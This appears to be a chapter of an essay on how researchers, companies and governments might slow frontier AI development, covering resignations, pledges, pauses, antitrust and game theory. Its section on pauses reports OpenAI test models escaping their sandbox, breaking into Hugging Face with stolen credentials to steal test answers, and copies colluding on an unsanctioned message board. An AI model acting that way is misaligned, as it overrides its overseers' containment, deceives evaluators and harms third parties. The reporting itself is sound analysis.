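Researchers can leave a paradigm by taking up other methods, resigning, or collectively stopping work. Their employers can also halt the work, and governments can force employers to do so.

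### Changing methods

Machine learning changed its main approach within the careers of people still working in it. Until 2012 most leading researchers used statistical methods and thought neural networks with many layers were impractical and theoretically inelegant. That year AlexNet, a network of this kind, made far fewer errors than its rivals at recognizing objects in photographs. Over the next decade this approach, known as deep learning, came to dominate the field.

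Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 scientists who had published at either of the two main machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they used software to score, from 0 to 100, how closely each scientist's new papers resembled their earlier ones. They compared these scores with how many papers each scientist published at those conferences and how often others cited them.

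Scientists who stayed close to their earlier work published more but had less influence. After 2013, ten extra points of similarity was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. The most prolific scientists and those in large, long-standing teams changed direction least. Highly cited scientists also changed slightly more slowly. Bao and colleagues point out that this reluctance may have been rational, since the most productive scientists had the most to lose.

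The citation penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, then grew until 2022. Over the same decade, the two older conferences took up the subjects typical of a conference that deep learning's pioneers founded in 2013. Scientists could therefore carry on as before for about three years with almost no penalty, until the field's rewards changed. This change didn't depend on anyone dying or retiring, unlike the changes described in research on the deaths of star scientists.

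The findings fit the idea that researchers followed the rewards but cannot prove it. Bao and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the penalty to the popularity of topics, and they could not separate reviewers' tastes from real differences in quality. When they matched persistent scientists with similar colleagues who had changed more, the citation gap shrank to about one percentile point, too small to distinguish from chance. They also warn that deep learning spread unusually fast, with help from industry.

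The shift to deep learning doesn't show whether researchers would leave a paradigm because it was dangerous. The scientists who made that shift were adopting methods that worked better and drew more citations. Someone who gave up large-scale training today would lose both advantages, and usually a high salary too. If the most established researchers were slow to change even when the field rewarded it, they are unlikely to change faster when the field penalizes it.

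AI researchers would also have no comparable research program to move to, and Kuhn thought that scientists need a rival paradigm before they abandon the old one. The task-specific systems that Gebru and Torres recommend could do many useful jobs, but they would not replace the general systems that AI companies want to build.

Conferences and public funders could change the rewards deliberately, for example by refusing papers on automating AI research. That would mainly affect academics, because the companies that build frontier AI can do research without publishing it.

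### Resigning

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict large amounts of text. In posts on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

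According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the researcher thought AI companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. In Chivers (2026), *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, he explains that Anthropic believes it is the only responsible laboratory, so it feels it has to get there first. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* adds that he thought stopping a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

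Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

Several people in the industry backed him in public, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic, wrote that there was "not yet a viable scientific plan" for the risks of recursively self-improving AI, and that many of her peers shared this view. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, offered to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, described a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic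 researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

Wang and Thomas wrote as current employees, and neither announced a resignation. Ten weeks later Anthropic sold shares to the public and was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Staff who wanted to leave on principle would have had to give up more each month they waited.

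By 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had responded with an essay asking the industry to slow down. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give outside safety evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs a third AI company, posted "Dario is right". The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei's reply to the resignation, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and notes that he also published a plan to keep building.

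Coxon probably hurried the companies more than he changed their minds. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported. The promise Altman matched also concerned inspection, and did not commit either company to train less capable models or to train them later.

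Earlier resignations had drawn less attention. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Other people take up the work that frightens their colleagues. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines who was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

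Resignations could matter more if they came from the tiny number of people who know how to direct AI research. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that companies put extraordinary value on these people, and that one major departure can prompt others. But if only worried people resign, the staff who remain will be less worried on average. Eugenicists recruited Britain's geneticists more easily once Bateson was no longer there to object.

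### Acting together

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signers, along with Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signers wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace" progress at the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

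The signers did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He thought they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. A copy of the list from the day of publication shows 1,134 signers. Almost a quarter of them, 267, were anonymous, even though the head of Anthropic had signed the statement.

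The biologists who wrote to *Science* in 1974 asked their colleagues to postpone particular experiments and postponed their own. They could do this because they ran their laboratories. An engineer at OpenAI does not decide what OpenAI trains, so asking the government for help made sense. But the signers gave up little by making the request, and the number of signatures does not show how many of them would stop working.

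*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal partly inspired by the biologists who renounced mirror life, describes a pledge to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months. The pledge would take effect only if enough researchers at every frontier company made it. They could then take leave, walk out, or do only safety research at work. An organizer would check that each person worked at one of the companies and keep the names secret until the condition was met. Meanwhile, a website would show the number of pledges at each company without naming the company.

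The condition protects people from acting alone, because nobody has to stop until many others do. It also gives each company's staff a veto. The proposal covers seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and nobody has to stop if even one of them falls short of the threshold.

The proposal also describes other obstacles. Participants could lose their jobs, and some have no savings to live on. Foreign researchers on the common H-1B visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, so those dismissed early in a walkout of several months could be forced to leave the country before it ended. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny and consequences worse than unemployment. The organizer would have to verify participants' employment without alerting employers, and according to the proposal, every way of doing this carries some risk. The proposer could not lead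 the effort and invited others to take it up.

A reader raised the deeper objection that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposer replied that companies still need their researchers, but conceded that the time when a walkout could make a big difference may be ending. If companies automate AI research, they will depend less on the people who might refuse to do it.

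### Pauses, dismissals and a lawsuit

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack computers, two of them exploited an unknown flaw to escape the isolated test environment and reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that it came from its own test. Nolan describes the models as stealing the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluators would score them (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated copies had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

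OpenAI had promised in its safety policy that if a model reached the "critical" level of risk, the company would pause development until it could build better controls. Several outside experts thought this episode might qualify. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it, but has not confirmed whether the episode qualified. Such a promise is weak because the company decides when it applies.

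OpenAI did pause some of its work twice in the following months. According to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (Axios, August 2026), on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for success. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the changes OpenAI made before and after resuming. The company trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Researchers must also pass a review before they release a model to other staff.

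These pauses resemble Asilomar more than an exit, because OpenAI stopped to make the work safer and then resumed it. They are still evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone, since OpenAI paused for up to two weeks at a time and remained one of the leaders. It is unclear whether OpenAI could pause for six months and keep that position.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that all three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the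 dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who is right, since a company may have good reasons to protect sensitive information. But the three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, that would weaken the promise Altman had made four weeks earlier, because evaluators with desks and badges will learn much less if the staff around them are afraid to talk.

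Companies also face legal risk if they slow down together. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, which could include agreeing to develop products more slowly. Amodei had therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that rivals could discuss safety, but Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the four plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request and Altman's reply. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying customers.

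Some critics suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. In *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Constantin notes that the companies could not request an individual exemption in Europe, because the EU abolished them in 2004.

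The suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agree on how fast to develop could also agree on other things. But the lawsuit gives executives a reason to talk less with one another about slowing down, whatever their motives. The molecular biologists of 1974 could agree on a pause by letter partly because they had no customers who could sue them.

### The argument about China

The United States gave up biological weapons when a president ordered it, and American officials could presumably stop frontier training faster than thousands of researchers could agree to stop. In the two months before *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with the Trump administration's export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model, according to Nolan. These measures limited who could use finished models but did not stop the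 companies from training new ones.

The Hugging Face break-in alarmed people inside and outside the companies and gave officials a concrete reason to go further. In November, California sued OpenAI over it, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). But the federal government argued against a pause. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

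In the 1930s, too, officials in different countries drew different conclusions from the same events. Norway, Sweden and Finland passed sterilization laws after newspapers had reported Germany's. Someone who fears a loss of control will take the break-in as a reason to slow down, while those who mainly fear China may take it as proof of how powerful these systems are and a reason to have the best ones.

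The money at stake in AI strengthens the second reading, because eugenics never promised its supporters returns on that scale. In an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization would find it very difficult to impose any restraints on it.

### The race as a game

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses game theory to ask when a race like this makes sense for the people in it. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and gives no benefit to the other. Each start also does expected damage *r* to both players. At *r* = 1, the damage a player expects from its own start cancels the benefit.

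If the damage from two starts adds up, each player's results are:

- both start: 1 − 2*r*
- only this player starts: 1 − *r*
- only the other player starts: −*r*
- neither starts: 0

Whatever the other player does, starting is better than waiting by 1 − *r*, so both players start if *r* is below 1. But if *r* is between 1/2 and 1, then 1 − 2*r* is negative, and both would have been better off if neither had started. At *r* = 3/4, for example, each ends up with −1/2 instead of 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had made it.

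Conitzer then makes the opposite assumption about damage, that recursive self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. A second start then adds no danger, so the expected damage is *r* whether one player starts or both do. A player whose rival has started might therefore as well start too. But if the rival waits and *r* is above 1, the player should wait as well. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a game in which each hunter wants to help catch a stag but will settle for a hare if the other might not turn up.

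| Size of the risk | Damage adds up | Second start adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below 1/2 | both start and both gain | both start and both gain |
| *r* between 1/2 and 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | both start and both gain |
| *r* above 1 | neither starts | Stag Hunt |

Conitzer prefers a different story for the Stag Hunt. Two people rent the halves of a house that may be extremely flammable, and both like candles. Neither would light one if living there alone. But if one is already burning candles, the other gains no safety by abstaining, because a house that flammable will burn down anyway. He thinks people could end up in this situation if they had always burned small, harmless candles and the shops suddenly sold only large ones. AI companies may similarly be used to pushing ahead because everyone did so when the systems were weaker.

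What an agreement to wait requires depends on which game the companies are playing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking the agreement, so it needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to wait as long as it trusts the other to do so, and inspections that provide this trust might be enough. The conditional walkout pledge also relies on assurance that others will take part.

The actual damage probably falls somewhere between the two assumptions. If the second start does half as much damage as the first, the same arithmetic gives a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, a Stag Hunt when it is between 1 and 2, and no reason for either side to start when it is above 2. A slowdown should therefore be easier to agree on when both sides think the danger is greater. That gives governments a reason to share evidence about risk with their rivals, even if they share nothing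 else.

But real companies disagree about the size of the risk. Coxon's account of Anthropic implies that the company considers its own work safer than its competitors'. If each of two companies estimates the damage at 1/4 from starting its own work and 3/2 from its rival starting, and damage adds up, both will start. Each then expects a result of −3/4, which is worse than if neither had started, and each blames the other. Companies that trust themselves and distrust their rivals can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though none considers itself reckless.

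Bessent's argument adds an extra loss for a country that waits while its rival starts. If that loss is large, the best response to a rival that starts is to start too, even when *r* is well above 1. That is a good argument against pausing alone, but not against a joint pause, because both countries starting is still worse than neither starting whenever 1 − 2*r* is negative. Someone who thinks the danger is small could reject a joint pause too, but would have to defend that estimate, and pointing to China does not support it.

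A joint pause would need inspections, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed after 1972. Some experts told Nolan that the way forward would be a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. Inspectors could probably find the large data centers that frontier training requires more easily than a germ laboratory inside a medicine factory. Better algorithms would be harder to detect, because researchers can develop them on a modest number of computers and then use them to get more out of a large data center.

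### How much time there is

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. All of its forecasters now think so. Previously, even the one who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

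| Program | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's sterilization law | Heron's criticism, 1913 | repeal, 1983 | 70 |
| Eugenics Record Office | Heron's criticism, 1913 | closure, 1939 | 26 |
| Lobotomy in the United States | Sobral Cid's criticism, 1937 | approval of chlorpromazine, 1954 | 17 |
| Recombinant DNA | Pollack's telephone call, 1971 | pause, 1974 | 3 |
| American biological weapons | scientists' petitions, 1966 | Nixon's order, 1969 | 3 |
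| Automated AI research | extinction statement, 2023 | forecast arrival, 2027 | 4 |

The last row shows the time available before the forecast event, while the other rows show how long people took to stop. The time available depends on which warning counts as the first. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, but nobody could have started one then, so 2023 is a fairer starting point. When employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, less than a year and a half remained before the end of 2027.

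If the forecast is right, AI researchers would have to act about as fast as the molecular biologists did, with far less control over the work and far more money at stake. They would also have to act before companies can automate their research, because after that a company could carry on through a walkout. Researchers would then lose much of their bargaining power at about the time the danger they fear became acute. Governments would keep more of theirs because they could still restrict data centers and chips.

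Other experts think there is more time. Kapoor and colleagues doubt most forecasts of self-improvement. Anthropic itself, in a post quoted by *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, expected that how quickly most people notice a change would depend on obstacles outside the laboratory, such as long drug trials and fixed election dates. Conitzer thinks self-improvement could fizzle out and leave somewhat better AI.

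Past predictions also give reason for caution. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months from runaway self-improvement. One engineer's mistake is weak evidence about forecasters who publish their reasoning, but the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates by more than a year in a single update and could move them back.

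If the dissenters are right, legislators and courts have time to act at something like their usual speed, but if the forecasters are right, only a decision to slow down would give them that time. Axios' *First look* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would open everything to outside scrutiny except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Even that would allow only 14 years, about half the time it took to close the Eugenics Record Office after Heron's pamphlet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the proposal, told Axios that the plan was worth recommending "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".
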